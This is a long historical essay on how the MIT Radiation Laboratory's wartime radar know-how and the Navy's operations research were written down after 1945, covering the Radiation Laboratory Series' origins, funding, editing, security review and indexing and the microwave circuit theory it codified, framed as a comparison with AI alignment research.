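# How wartime radar and operations research were written down after 1945, and what AI alignment's unwritten knowledge lacks by comparison

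## Radar and operations research before the textbooks, 1940 to 1944

Between 1945 and 1953, American scientists who had spent the Second World War on secret military work turned much of what they had learned into books. The largest product was the Radiation Laboratory Series, 27 technical volumes on radar and microwave electronics, plus an index. Staff of the Radiation Laboratory, MIT's wartime radar laboratory, wrote nearly all of it, and McGraw-Hill published it from 1947 to 1953. *Methods of Operations Research*, by Philip Morse and George Kimball, is a single volume on how civilian analysts studied US Navy operations. A classified edition appeared just after the war and a public one in 1951. Both works codified know-how, meaning they put it into a form that people who were not there could study and use. They offer a comparison for AI alignment, the research on making AI systems act as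 their developers and users intend, where much of the working knowledge is held inside a few companies.

During the war, newcomers had no textbook on microwave radar or naval analysis. They learned from colleagues, secret reports and the equipment.

### Pulse radar and the magnetron

A pulse radar sends a short burst of radio waves in a beam and times the echo. The waves travel out and back at about 300,000 kilometres per second, so the distance to the target is half the delay times that speed (R = ct/2). An echo that arrives 100 microseconds after the pulse comes from an object 15 kilometres away, and the direction of the antenna gives the bearing. Vannevar Bush headed the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the US agency that paid for wartime civilian research. In his foreword to Keith Henney's *Index* (1953), the last volume of the Series, he traced the method to Gregory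 Breit and Merle Tuve, who in 1925 used short pulses to measure the height of reflecting layers in the upper atmosphere.

The width of a radar beam in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna, so a shorter wavelength lets an antenna of a given size separate directions more finely. At 10 centimetres, a dish one metre across gives a beam of about 6 degrees. At 1.5 metres, an antenna would have to be 15 metres across to do as well, and no night fighter could carry that. Radar engineers in Britain, Germany and the United States understood the advantage of short wavelengths before 1940, but had no tube that gave enough power at them. The best American tube, the klystron, gave about one watt at 10 centimetres.

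In February 1940 John Randall and Harry Boot, at the University of Birmingham, built the cavity magnetron, a metal block with chambers cut into it. A magnetic field bends a stream of electrons past the mouths of the chambers, which resonate at a frequency fixed by their size. (In Henney, Karl Compton, MIT's president, credited the invention to Mark Oliphant, who headed the department.) That autumn Sir Henry Tizard led a British mission to the United States to trade military secrets, and it brought a magnetron. Bell Telephone Laboratories measured the magnetron's output at about 15 kilowatts at a wavelength of 10 centimetres. Microwave radar was now an engineering problem that almost nobody in America had worked on.

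### The Radiation Laboratory

President Roosevelt set up the National Defense Research Committee, a civilian body that OSRD later absorbed, in June 1940. The committee wanted a laboratory for the new radar. A first site in Washington was too small and the Army withdrew the second, a hangar at Bolling Field, so Bush and his colleagues asked MIT for 11,000 square feet of floor space at short notice. About 15 physicists assembled there on 10 November 1940. The founders named it the "Radiation Laboratory" as cover, because that suggested nuclear physics of the kind Ernest Lawrence did at Berkeley.

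The laboratory recruited physicists partly because the British had done well with them and partly because industry was already taking the radio engineers. Lawrence, who helped with the hiring, turned to people who had built cyclotrons, which, like radar, need pulses of high-frequency power. Even so, most of the first group had never heard of microwaves or of finding aircraft by radio, according to Lee DuBridge, who directed the laboratory throughout and wrote a short account of it for Henney. Many of the people who later produced the standard reference on the subject began as students of it, taught by British visitors.

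The laboratory's staff learned by building. The first set, which ran on an MIT roof in early January 1941, had one antenna for sending and another for receiving. An aircraft needed a set with a single antenna, but then the outgoing pulse would wreck the delicate crystal that detected the echo. The receiver needed a switch that would protect the crystal during the pulse and let the faint echo through microseconds later. James Lawson, one of the few on the staff with serious experience of amateur radio, made a workable one within about a week, using a klystron tube as the buffer. A set flew in an Army bomber in March, and in May the laboratory handed a model to Bell for production.

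By the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the laboratory had more than 400 staff. At the end of the war it had just under 4,000, occupied half a million square feet of buildings, and had worked on about 100 models of radar for land, sea and air. By then, factories had delivered more than $1.5 billion worth of equipment that began in the laboratory.

DuBridge thought that people misdescribed the place when they called it a research laboratory. Research in the true sense, he wrote, was "only a small, though vital, part" of what it did. His full list has eleven functions. It starts with research on microwave techniques, the development of components and the design of whole systems, and these took most of the effort in the early days. The rest of the list grew as sets reached the forces:

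- work with manufacturers on production designs, and the making of small batches for immediate use;
- field trials of pilot models, and operational trials, often in battle;
- fitting military tactics and equipment design to each other;
- help to the services in introducing and modifying sets and in training the people who ran and repaired them;
- reports from the field back to the designers;
- exchange with every other radar laboratory, at home and abroad.

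The balance between research and other work affected what people could later write down. Research produced results that a physicist would recognise as publishable, such as how waves travel in metal pipes or how to shape an antenna. Most of the other work produced knowledge about a particular radar set, factory or squadron. DuBridge recalled a constant struggle to protect long-term research from the pressure for equipment. When the work moved to wavelengths near 1 centimetre, a sister laboratory at Columbia University took a leading part, partly because OSRD's radar managers had deliberately shielded it from that pressure.

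In 1940 the parts for a microwave radar did not exist, from detector crystals to timing circuits that worked in millionths of a second. The laboratory's two largest divisions spent the war making them. A manual written in 1942 for any of these parts would have described a version that was about to be replaced.

### The Navy's Operations Research Group

Operations research also grew out of radar. *The Origins of OR*, a history page from the American professional society INFORMS, traces the term "operational research" to British scientists who worked out how to fit radar into the Royal Air Force's tactics. By 1941 the term covered scientific help with tactics and planning, whether or not it involved technology. Americans called the field operations research, the scientific study of operations to give those in charge a quantitative basis for decisions. INFORMS notes that much of the wartime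 work was gathering data and doing basic statistics, with the theory of search among the exceptions.

In the spring of 1942 German submarines were sinking ships along the American coast. Captain W. D. Baker, who ran the Atlantic Fleet's anti-submarine unit in Boston, asked for civilian scientists, and Morse, an MIT physicist, organised a group under an OSRD contract with Columbia University. It began in April and was soon called the Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group. By October 1944 most of its members were working on other problems, and the Navy renamed it the Operations Research Group that month.

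Its members were civilians. Field postings away from Washington took more than half of the group's effort in the first year and more than a third over the whole war. An analyst at a coastal headquarters worked beside the operations officer, read the records of searches and attacks, and helped plan the next ones. At Trinidad, analysts organised the local statistics, worked out the details of submarine hunts and saw how aircraft radar sets behaved in ordinary use, which could differ a good deal from how they behaved in tests. At Casablanca, an analyst helped lay out a barrier of aircraft and destroyers across the Strait of Gibraltar, which trapped three submarines by the group's own count. Others went to sea, one on an escort carrier hunting submarines in the Atlantic and another on a war patrol in an American submarine.

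On their field postings, analysts tried out their ideas on the people who would have to use them and learned what the group's wartime history called the operational "facts of life". Morse's headquarters moved people between field and office as the war shifted, so that someone who had learned how crews searched in practice could talk with a colleague working on the mathematics of search.

### How know-how travelled

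Both organisations had plenty of written material. The Radiation Laboratory exchanged many letters and reports with its British counterparts. Naval analysts wrote memoranda to give individual officers quick answers. Work that took more than a few days became a numbered study, which might go to one or two offices or, if it proved widely useful, to several hundred. Members of the naval group posted to London collected British reports and sent them to Washington. The group also kept one person in Washington, always someone just back from the field, to make sure analysts at distant bases got what they needed.

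People carried a great deal of knowledge that the reports left out. E. G. Bowen, a British radar physicist from the Tizard mission, stayed to explain airborne radar to the new Radiation Laboratory. Kenneth Bainbridge went from there to Britain in 1941 for a long visit to its laboratories, and many others followed. From 1943 the Radiation Laboratory had a branch at Malvern, on the grounds of Britain's largest radar establishment. Scientists from Canada, Australia and New Zealand worked alongside the staff in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for months at a time. The Army and Navy kept liaison offices in the building, and most of the important manufacturers had engineers there too.

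Sometimes the expert travelled with the machine. In June 1941 Dale Corson accompanied an early American night-fighter radar to England in a Canadian aircraft for trials against the British equivalent. The American set had a worse receiver but a more powerful transmitter, and the two sides put together a set that beat both. They needed both sets, and people who understood them, in one place to learn which half of each design to keep, because exchanging specifications would not have shown them.

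Production is the better test of how much written documents could convey, because manufacturers did receive drawings. A faithful copy of a laboratory prototype often failed to perform like the prototype, and engineers had to rework much of the equipment before a factory could build it. One firm that made waveguides, the metal pipes that carry microwaves, had previously made automobile locks. Such a company could cut metal to size, but its people had no experience with pipes whose inside dimensions determine how a wave behaves. Laboratory staff had to introduce them to the technique and often had to help develop the production method.

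All this made the work depend on particular people. In the spring of 1944, the Massachusetts director of the military draft demanded fifty men from the laboratory. Compton protested to the Undersecretary of War, and OSRD got them exempted. The argument was that young scientists had training in microwaves that their seniors often lacked, so they were hard to replace. Good manuals would have weakened this argument by making it easier to train replacements.

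Engineers at firms without radar contracts, and students at universities without wartime laboratories, had no reports on radar to read and no visitors to ask about it. Recruits signed secrecy agreements before they learned what the laboratory was for. Compton remembered that at Army manoeuvres in 1940, even generals could not go near the radar unless they were directly involved in operating it.

### Tacit and uncodified knowledge

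Know-how that moves in this way is usually called tacit knowledge, a term from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. *Introduction* (Arena, 2012) summarises his account in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), where tacit knowledge is the "unarticulated" knowledge that underlies a skilful performance. A cyclist, for example, stays upright without being able to say how. In its broad sense, the term covers whatever people can do or judge but have not stated, whether or not they could state it.

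That breadth causes trouble because it puts the secret dimensions of a magnetron in the same class as a cyclist's sense of balance. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist of science Harry Collins divides this knowledge by what prevents people from stating it. He came to the subject by studying how physicists learned to build a laser.

Collins calls *relational* tacit knowledge "tacit for no deep reason". Its holders may be keeping a secret, or they may not realise what the learner needs to be told, which Collins calls mismatched saliences. Knowledge that its holders have had no time to write down also belongs here, since Chicago Reference's description of Collins's book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* defines this kind as things we could describe if someone made the effort. *Somatic* tacit knowledge lies in what the body can do, and the standard example is balancing on a bicycle.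 Collins thinks science can in principle explain it, though the explanation may be of little help to a learner. *Collective* tacit knowledge comes from belonging to a group and sharing its judgement. Collins gives the example of a master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable depends on the society that eats the bread. Collins sees no way at present to make this kind explicit.

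Wartime radar plausibly involved all of these kinds of knowledge. The magnetron was a secret. The lock maker's difficulty looks like mismatched saliences, since a physicist who had worked with waveguides for two years might not think to mention which dimensions mattered. Adjusting an unreliable set by hand is partly somatic, and deciding that a set was good enough to send to a squadron relied on judgement that designers and officers had formed together. These assignments have to be guesses because, as Collins explains, the kinds usually occur together and feel the same to the learner, who in every case gets the knowledge by spending time with someone who has it. Corson's need to fly to England therefore does not show how much of his knowledge he could have written down.

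Some economists had come to treat scientific information as codified knowledge, and so as a kind of commodity. Critics answered that part of what scientists know is tacit and cannot be codified. *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (Cowan, David and Foray, 2000) argues that much of what is called tacit is merely uncodified, meaning that someone could write it down but the cost would exceed the return. A group may also share a "codebook" of terms and procedures that its members once learned explicitly and no longer need to open. A visitor who sees no document in use wrongly concludes that the skill cannot be put into words. *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* uses the same framework to describe the range between knowledge that nobody can articulate and knowledge that is fully codified. A good deal of microwave practice in 1943 must have fallen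 somewhere in that range.

The argument that knowledge goes unwritten because writing it down isn't worth the time fits the war years well. An engineer who spent a week on a chapter lost a week of work on a radar set that a squadron was waiting for. Secrecy kept the number of readers small, and the technique might change before they finished reading. It was quicker to walk down the corridor and talk to a colleague. If this was the main obstacle, the end of the war would remove most of it by giving engineers time to write and allowing many more people to read their work.

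But cost explains only why people did not try to write down what they knew, not how much they would have managed to convey. Collins, like Polanyi, answers the economists that marks on a page mean nothing until someone interprets them, and that the reader must bring the ability to do so. A complete drawing of a waveguide meant something different to the lock maker than to the physicist who drew it. The only way to find out how much of that difference a book could make up was to write one. In the autumn of 1944, with the war in Europe apparently near its end, I. I. Rabi, an associate director of the Radiation Laboratory, proposed doing so.

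## How the Radiation Laboratory Series was written, 1944 to 1953

The Series became broader than Rabi had proposed. He had in mind books on basic microwave theory and on techniques from wartime radar work, and the laboratory's first outlines covered only those. The fullest first-hand account of what followed is six pages in Henney by Louis Ridenour, the physicist who became editor-in-chief. The National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993) also credits Rabi with the plan.

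Robert Buderi's history of radar, *The Invention That Changed the World* (1996), gives Rabi's reasons. Rabi thought that five years of radar research had produced about twenty years' worth of ordinary progress in subjects such as antenna design and microwave circuits. The Radiation Laboratory was an emergency organisation, and plans for closing it already existed. Bell Telephone Laboratories would carry on after the war with its engineers and files in place, and Rabi feared that it would end up as the only holder of the knowledge. A company that stays together can keep its know-how without writing a textbook, but the Radiation Laboratory had to write its knowledge down because its staff were about to scatter to universities and firms across the country.

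Some of the staff objected to writing books while soldiers were still fighting. In December 1944, during the Battle of the Bulge, several of them confronted Rabi about it. According to Louis Brown's *A Radar History of World War II* (1999), Rabi left for Los Alamos for a while to escape the criticism. Ridenour didn't mention the quarrel and wrote only that planning stopped when the winter's fighting made it clear that the war was not over.

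The objectors had a case, since the laboratory still had urgent war work. The National Defense Research Committee's classified summary report on radar, printed in 1946, describes how the laboratory had begun to turn towards the Pacific in late 1944 but then had to concentrate on Europe again because of the German offensive in the Ardennes.

Planning resumed in late spring 1945. Ridenour was appointed in May, and his Office of Publications, the laboratory unit that wrote and edited the Series, started work about 1 June. Progress was slow because most of the staff cared more about finishing their radar sets than describing old ones. Many people expected the war against Japan to last two more years. Ridenour had to choose authors and then, in his word, induce them to take part.

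According to Buderi, the opposition disappeared almost as soon as Japan surrendered in August, and about 250 staff stayed on as authors and editors. The laboratory spent the next five months shutting down, and as each project ended, the Office of Publications took on some of its people.

This is fairly good evidence that know-how often goes unwritten because experts lack the time or funding to write it down. The people who resisted writing in December 1944 knew nearly as much about radar then as they did a year later. But by then no squadron was waiting for their next set, and the government was willing to pay them to write. Even so, many of those who stayed postponed or gave up fellowships, professorships and jobs in industry.

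### Public books and secret reports

Rabi's idea fitted a larger effort in Washington, where President Roosevelt had told every federal agency to write the history of its wartime work. Bush thought a chronology would be of little help to later researchers with related problems, so in addition to histories, OSRD produced summary technical reports and a set of technical monographs that included the Series.

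In the foreword he wrote for the index volume in February 1953, Bush gave his reason for the documentation. He wrote that a scientist's notebook records failures as well as successes so that other people need not repeat them. He hoped the OSRD record would keep military researchers from exploring paths that others had already followed without success.

The Series could serve that purpose only in part. Most of its pages deal with the development of components, and DuBridge noted that the Series omitted much of even that work for lack of space. Describing a dead end left less room for designs that worked. Dead ends were more likely to appear in the roughly 2,000 progress and interim reports that the laboratory and OSRD's other radar contractors wrote during the war. Alfred Loomis, who headed the National Defense Research Committee's radar division, wrote in the 1946 report that the Series did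 not duplicate these reports. He had them indexed and microfilmed, but only readers with access to the classified summary reports could get the films.

Radar research was published openly because the services had declassified so much of it. In their foreword to the same volume, Bush and James Conant, the committee's chairman, wrote that some research declassified by the end of 1945 was of wide enough interest to justify open monographs. They contrasted radar with submarine warfare research, which was still largely classified and interested fewer people. The submarine work filled more than twenty of the roughly seventy volumes in the committee's secret report. Radar filled only three, and Loomis described the Series as a supplement to those three.

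The laboratory's history was published much later than its technical volumes. The laboratory had brought in a historian, Henry Guerlac, who wrote a long account of how it began, what it built and how its people worked with the forces in the field. In 1946 Loomis expected Little, Brown to publish the account, but in 1953 DuBridge wrote that nobody had a means of publishing it. It appeared in 1987. Until then, outsiders could buy 27 volumes on the laboratory's techniques but had to rely on much shorter accounts of how it had operated.

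### The contract and the money

Ridenour found the writing difficult but straightforward to organise. He wrote that arranging publication was "far more troublesome", mainly because nobody had done anything like it before. Federal money had paid for the laboratory, so the Government Printing Office had to approve the arrangements. Its officials decided that a commercial publisher would be fastest. The Office of Publications approached the leading technical publishers and received proposals from three, of which McGraw-Hill's was the most favourable to the government.

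MIT had to sign as the legal author of the books, because OSRD's contract for the laboratory was with MIT. It would be promising manuscripts that hundreds of people had yet to write, with only their good faith as a guarantee, just as they were leaving for new jobs elsewhere. Ridenour thought the talks could easily have collapsed at this point. He credited James Killian, then MIT's vice-president, and Curtis Benjamin, then a vice-president of McGraw-Hill, with saving the negotiations. They had a signed contract on 14 November 1945, less than seven weeks before the laboratory closed.

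MIT had taken a similar risk in 1941, when it guaranteed half a million dollars of the laboratory's salaries for the coming year before Congress had approved the money. John D. Rockefeller Jr. guaranteed the same amount.

The laboratory paid for the writing out of its ordinary budget until the end of 1945, when it closed. OSRD then set aside $500,000 to keep the Office of Publications going on its own for the first six months of 1946, by which time the editors thought they could finish. This sum was about one three-thousandth of the value of the radar equipment that factories had delivered from the laboratory's designs, and about $32 for each page of the finished books. McGraw-Hill paid separately for typesetting, printing and binding.

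Because taxpayers had paid for the manuscripts, the royalties that would normally go to authors went to the US Treasury. They had reached $132,367 by January 1953, and Ridenour thought they might eventually cover the whole direct cost of preparing the books.

That was optimistic. *The Radiation Laboratory Series* (1951), a short notice in Physics Today on the completion of the technical volumes, reports that the Treasury had received more than $80,000 by that spring. Royalties were so far arriving at less than $30,000 a year, and at that pace the rest of the half million would have taken more than twelve years, longer than McGraw-Hill's copyright had left to run.

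Physics Today also reported McGraw-Hill's estimate that the government had saved about $260,000 by not issuing the material as official technical reports. The publisher had an interest in that figure, and the notice does not show how the company calculated it.

The contract limited McGraw-Hill's copyright on each volume to ten years from publication, so anyone could reprint the earliest volumes from 1957 and the last technical ones from 1961. This followed OSRD's policy on monographs, which Irvin Stewart, its executive secretary, described in his administrative history of the agency (1948). A publisher was to hold copyright only for as long as it reasonably needed to secure a first edition. Ten years gave McGraw-Hill time to recover the cost of printing 27 specialised books without letting any company control the material for a generation. Rabi had feared that Bell would monopolise the knowledge,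 and a permanent copyright would have given a publisher a weaker form of that monopoly.

### The Office of Publications at work

The editors had an outline for each volume before its authors started writing, and by the end of 1945 they had outlines for nearly the whole Series. By then they had expanded the plan well beyond Rabi's, adding books on whole systems, among them radar beacons and Loran, the laboratory's long-range navigation system, and on specialised subjects such as mechanical computing devices. In May 1946 the journal *Nature* announced 29 titles and an index, and 27 of those titles appeared.

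Ridenour thought physically producing the manuscripts was as formidable a job as writing them. He had to have the text and illustrations for 27 technical books ready in six months. His staff estimated needing about 75 typists at the busiest time, about 100 draftsmen for the line drawings, and a ton and a half of paper. These estimates proved surprisingly accurate. Charles Newton, the production manager, ran the typing, drafting and photography. He already had the photographic service he had managed for the laboratory during the war.

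About 175 people typed and drew for the roughly 250 authors and editors in Buderi's account. An author could hand over a rough sketch of a circuit and get back a finished figure. A physicist writing a book on the same subject in a university department would have had to find most of that help himself. The volumes average more than 570 pages each.

With so many authors, the editors also had to keep notation and abbreviations consistent from one volume to the next. No existing manual suited this kind of technical writing, so a group led by Leon Linford, a member of the editorial board, wrote one for the authors and editors. McGraw-Hill lent the Office a style specialist, Monica Stevens, to help. Ridenour gave most of the credit for what uniformity the Series has to Linford's group, Stevens, and Elizabeth Gile, who later became McGraw-Hill's editor-in-chief.

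Fifty-three names appear on the jackets, but Ridenour counted the actual authors in the hundreds. The board had fifteen members, including Ridenour and his deputy, George Collins, and several of them also edited or wrote volumes. One of them, James Lawson, had built the laboratory's first switch for a single-antenna radar in 1941. He and George Uhlenbeck edited the 1950 volume on detecting faint signals.

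The editors also had to cover radar work done elsewhere, because DuBridge wanted the Series to give a reasonably complete account of radar technique in all the Allied countries at the end of the war. The military liaison officers and company engineers already in the building made this easier. Mervin Kelly, executive vice-president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, had members of his staff read and comment on manuscripts before publication. Ridenour found their comments very helpful for correcting mistakes and filling gaps. Bell's engineers were among the few people outside the laboratory who could recognise a gap in a chapter on magnetrons or receivers, and they gave up a little of the advantage that had worried Rabi when they filled one.

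To cover British work, the Office brought in B. V. Bowden, a scientist with the British Air Commission in Washington. He obtained documents from Britain, checked that the authors had not overlooked important British results, and did some of the writing himself. Even so, Ridenour added a reminder in 1953 of how much the whole field owed to the British laboratories.

### A political statement

Chris Bissell, who studied the history of control engineering at Britain's Open University, considered the Series a political statement as well as a technological one. He saw it as a declaration to the world that the United States would be the postwar intellectual leader in science and technology, as well as the leading economic and political power. Kent Lundberg quotes him in a guide to the volumes that Lundberg wrote for an MIT web page in 2002.

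The books' distribution gives this some support. Stewart recorded that OSRD bought about 400 copies of each volume and sent 125 of them to the Library of Congress for exchange with other countries. Bowden's appointment points the other way, since an editor who mainly wanted to advertise American leadership had little reason to hire a British scientist to make sure British work was properly credited.

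Neither fact settles what the organisers intended. DuBridge gave a plainer reason in his foreword to the technical volumes. He wrote that the material might be of great value to science and engineering and should be published as soon as security allowed. Bissell's reading explains what the Series conveyed to readers abroad better than it explains why Rabi proposed it, since 27 American books on microwaves would have conveyed American leadership whether or not anyone had planned it.

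### Security and patents

The services had declassified a great deal of technical material by the end of 1945, but every volume still needed formal security clearance. Ridenour's office got it in two stages. While settling the outlines, the editors reviewed them with a special committee of eight from the Army, the Navy and the Army Air Forces. They removed any doubtful entry that the committee could not confirm was unclassified. When the manuscripts were ready, the same committee checked that the authors had kept to what it had agreed.

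Getting the plan approved first saved a lot of effort, because authors knew which subjects were safe before they started writing. If they had submitted chapters only after writing them, a censor might have cut months of work. The people who read the finished text had also approved the plan. Ridenour reported that clearance, usually troublesome, had caused very little difficulty.

At least one subject was left out of the Series. The laboratory had developed a material called HARP, whose makers could set its electrical and magnetic properties. Layers of it could absorb radar waves and so help hide objects from radar. Loomis stated that the article on HARP was kept out of the Series for security reasons. It went instead into the National Defense Research Committee's secret report, where it takes up four chapters. That report also contains the committee's detailed account of military aircraft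 radar, including installation, maintenance and performance.

A second review protected patents that the government held on wartime inventions. If an author misdated an invention or credited it to the wrong person, someone might use the passage to challenge a patent. Captain R. A. Lavender, OSRD's chief patent adviser, helped to set up the procedure, and John Batchelor read most of the manuscripts. Much of the formal clearance happened after the Office of Publications had closed, so officials at OSRD's MIT liaison office and Washington headquarters had to complete it.

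### How much was finished when the laboratory closed

Buderi's account, as reported, differs from Ridenour's on the dates. In Buderi's account, work on the Series started in late 1944 under Ridenour's editorship, and most of the manuscripts were complete when the laboratory closed on 31 December 1945. Ridenour wrote that the Series had no editor-in-chief until May 1945, and that by the end of that year the outlines were nearly all done but the writing was only "well under way".

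The disagreement about the start depends partly on what counts as work. Rabi's group drew up outlines in 1944, and the December quarrel is hard to explain unless someone had already asked the staff for something. But the systematic effort, with an office and an editor, began the following summer.

Ridenour's account of when the manuscripts were finished is more convincing than Buderi's. He ran the office, though he was writing seven years later. OSRD is unlikely to have set aside $500,000 for six more months of work if most of the manuscripts had already been complete. Buderi gives the total cost of the project as $495,024. This is so close to the sum reserved for 1946 that it may well be what the Office spent after the laboratory closed. If so, much of the work would have been done that year. DuBridge wrote that the staff completed the bulk of the manuscript in the six to nine months after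 the war, a period that ended between February and June 1946. His dates fit Ridenour's account well but are too imprecise to rule out Buderi's.

The publication dates in Lundberg's list on the MIT page also suggest that a good deal remained to be done:

| Year | Technical volumes published |
|---|---|
| 1947 | 5 |
| 1948 | 15 |
| 1949 | 4 |
| 1950 | 1 |
| 1951 | 2 |

Ridenour was clear that clearance and printing caused only some of the delay. When the Office of Publications closed, many authors still had substantial writing and editing to do. They did it unpaid, in their spare time from new jobs, and the last few manuscripts were badly late. The final technical volume, on how short radio waves travel through the atmosphere, came out on 22 March 1951. Buderi could still be right if "complete" meant that most volumes existed in first draft.

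This difference affects what the Series shows about writing down the knowledge of an organisation that is breaking up. If Buderi is right, the laboratory nearly finished the writing before its people left. On Ridenour's account, the writing took half a year of separate funding after the laboratory closed, then several years of unpaid work by people no longer obliged to do it. MIT relied on the authors' good faith, and all the books eventually appeared. The secret reports got less care. Series authors corrected their proofs, but the National Defense Research Committee's radar volume carries a notice warning of errors, because the staff had produced it under great pressure and the author had not been able to check the final version.

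### Henney's index

Linford had intended to prepare a general index while the Office of Publications was still open, but some manuscripts came in late. By the time they arrived, he had too little time outside his own profession, and Keith Henney, an editor at McGraw-Hill, took over.

Henney expected a simple job. By his count the 27 volumes had 15,476 pages (Physics Today had put it at more than 16,000), and each volume already had its own index. But the indexes differed in length and style, and a merged index would have been nearly useless. The bare entry "amplifier" is clear enough in a book about one type of circuit but too vague in an index to 27 books on electronics, so Henney added qualifying words to many thousands of entries. He listed all antennas under "antenna", whatever their purpose, and did the same for beacons. Where a volume's index was thin, he went back to the text and added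 material he thought a reader in 1953 would want.

Henney also cut entries that gave the reader almost no information, such as a passing mention of a particular vacuum tube, the 6SA7. He cut many others because he judged that time had made them unimportant. The oldest volumes had been out for six years, and the wartime work in them was at least eight years old. The cuts left the volumes themselves unchanged but made techniques he considered obsolete harder to find. To find out whether someone had already tried an old idea, which was the use Bush had in mind in the same volume's foreword, a researcher would have to search the individual indexes.

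Henney also removed every author's name from the general index, along with most names of companies and laboratories. Lundberg considers this unfortunate, because anyone tracing the history of control engineering cannot use the index to look up every mention of Nyquist, the Bell engineer whose work on feedback underlies much of the field. Bissell (1996), in *Textbooks and subtexts*, argued that textbooks written after a scientific revolution hide the revolution that produced them, and gave the new control engineering books of the 1940s as an example. An index that lists only subjects adds to that effect, because it presents the techniques without the people who worked them out.

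The missing names caused a practical problem in 1953 too. Most of the people who had built the wartime equipment were still working, and an engineer who could not make a circuit perform as the book described might have written to one of them. To find out whom to ask, he had to go back to the separate volumes, and only some of their indexes listed authors.

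## How the Series turned microwave practice into theory

The first four volumes of the Series cover whole systems. Most of the other 23 each deal with one stage in handling a radar pulse, from the generator that makes it to the screen that shows its echo.

| Volumes | Subjects |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Whole systems: radar, radar for navigation, beacons, Loran |
| 5–7 | Sources of power: pulse generators, magnetrons, klystrons and triodes |
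| 8–11 | Microwave circuits, waveguides and microwave measurement |
| 12–13 | Antennas, and how short waves travel through the atmosphere |
| 14–16 | Duplexers, crystal rectifiers and mixers |
| 17–22 | General electronics: components, amplifiers, waveforms, timing, instruments, displays |
| 23–24 | Receivers and the detection of faint signals |
| 25–27 | Servomechanisms, antenna scanners and their covers, mechanical computing devices |

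Duplexers are the switches that let one antenna both send and receive, like the one Lawson built in 1941.

*MIT Radiation Laboratory Series* (Knight, 2013) lists chapter headings and authors, and the same names recur across subjects. The physicist Edward Purcell, for example, wrote the chapter on radar range in volume 1, the introduction to volume 8 on circuits, and the chapter on standing waves in volume 11 on measurement. Within a volume, theory tends to come first. The book on magnetrons starts with the resonant chambers and the motion of the electrons, then covers design, and then construction, which begins on page 649.

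Two problems show most clearly how the Series turned practice into theory. Engineers had to get power through a waveguide without losing much to reflections, and to predict how far away a radar could detect a target.

### Why ordinary circuit theory failed

The waveguide in a radar set has bends, joints and branches. Each one reflects some of the power back towards the magnetron, so less reaches the antenna, and a strong reflection can also disturb the magnetron's frequency. Early in the war, engineers solved this by trial and error. They put a thin metal plate with an opening in it, known as an iris or window, across the waveguide so that its reflection would cancel the unwanted one. If it did not, the engineers changed the opening or moved the plate and measured again. Each solution applied to one joint at one wavelength.

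At lower frequencies, two numbers, inductance and resistance, describe a simple coil well enough for an engineer to calculate how it will behave in any circuit without working out the magnetic field around it. Montgomery, Dicke and Purcell (1948) explained in *Principles of Microwave Circuits* why this shortcut fails at microwave frequencies.

Purcell's opening chapter starts with a coil and a capacitor that resonate at 30 million cycles per second. If every dimension is a hundred times smaller, the circuit resonates at 3,000 million, which corresponds to a wavelength of 10 centimetres. But the smaller circuit loses ten times the share of its energy in each cycle, and it can store only about a thousandth as much before the insulation breaks down. Microwave engineers instead used a hollow metal cylinder roughly as large as the wavelength. It resonates well, but no single part of it is the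 inductance or the capacitance.

Voltage also becomes ambiguous. The voltage between two points is the sum of the electric field along a path from one to the other. When the points are a sizable fraction of a wavelength apart, different paths give different sums. Measuring with a wire does not resolve the ambiguity, because at these frequencies the wire is itself a transmission line whose current varies along its length.

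Maxwell's equations, which govern electric and magnetic fields, still apply inside the pipe, so in principle an engineer could solve them for each new part. Purcell thought this hopelessly difficult in all but the simplest cases, and any change to the part would usually create an entirely new problem. Without some other method, he wrote, engineers would have a few solved cases and many devices "designed by trial and error and imperfectly understood".

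### Equivalent circuits

The other method was to describe each part only by its effect on the waves outside it. An engineer needs to know how much power leaves through each arm of a junction and how much comes back, and with what delay, but seldom needs to know the field inside. A few circuit elements, together called the part's equivalent circuit, can reproduce all of these effects.

Equivalent circuits work because of how waves travel in a waveguide, which is a metal pipe. The field inside is a sum of patterns called modes, and engineers normally choose the pipe's dimensions so that only one mode can travel. An obstacle excites many others, but they die away within a short distance. Further along the pipe, the obstacle only changes the size and timing of the travelling mode. A few numbers describing this change are therefore enough to capture the effect there of the complicated field near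 the obstacle.

Marcuvitz (1951), in *Waveguide Handbook*, stressed that representing a microwave part as a circuit splits the work into two independent jobs. Someone must first solve a hard three-dimensional field problem once to find the values of the circuit elements. Everyone else can then treat the part as an ordinary circuit and work out power, frequency response or resonance mostly by algebra. They can also join several parts without solving the field problem again.

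A junction with N arms has only N(N + 1)/2 unknown values, which means three for a part with one way in and one way out, and six for a T-junction. Symmetry reduces the number further, and a very thin window has only one. Marcuvitz pointed out that an engineer can often work out the form of the circuit from the shape of the part, before solving any field equations.

Purcell gave a strict test of whether a description of a circuit was complete. The description is complete if it correctly predicts what an engineer will measure at any arm, at any frequency, whatever loads are connected to the other arms.

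Some general rules hold whatever the part's shape. Purcell hoped these would save engineers from trying to build circuits with impossible properties. For example, a junction of three waveguides that absorbs no power must reflect some of the power entering at least one of its arms. Engineers would like to remove this reflection by filing the junction, but a proof of only a few lines shows that they can't remove it from all three arms at once.

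If such a junction existed, and waves passed equally well in either direction between any two arms, all the power entering one arm would have to leave by the other two. This could hold for all three arms only if each sent half its power to each of the others. If one unit of power entered arm 1 and another entered arm 2 at the same time, half a unit would come out of each of those arms. Two waves, each carrying half a unit, would arrive at arm 3. If their timing made them add, the amplitude would double and the power would be four times half a unit, which is two units. Three units would come out in total when only two went in, so the junction is impossible. A fourth arm removes the difficulty, and engineers used a four-armed junction called the magic T for purposes that no three-armed junction could serve.

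### Schwinger, Marcuvitz and the *Waveguide Handbook*

According to Marcuvitz's preface, a group at the Radiation Laboratory worked systematically from 1942 to 1946 to find the values of the circuit elements, and the theoretical physicist Julian Schwinger played the dominant part.

Schwinger turned the field problem into an integral equation. For a window, the unknown is the electric field across the opening. That field determines the strength of every mode on both sides of the plate, and therefore the magnetic field on both sides. The two magnetic fields must match across the opening, which gives a single equation for the unknown field. This equation covers only the opening, whereas the earlier equations covered the whole pipe.

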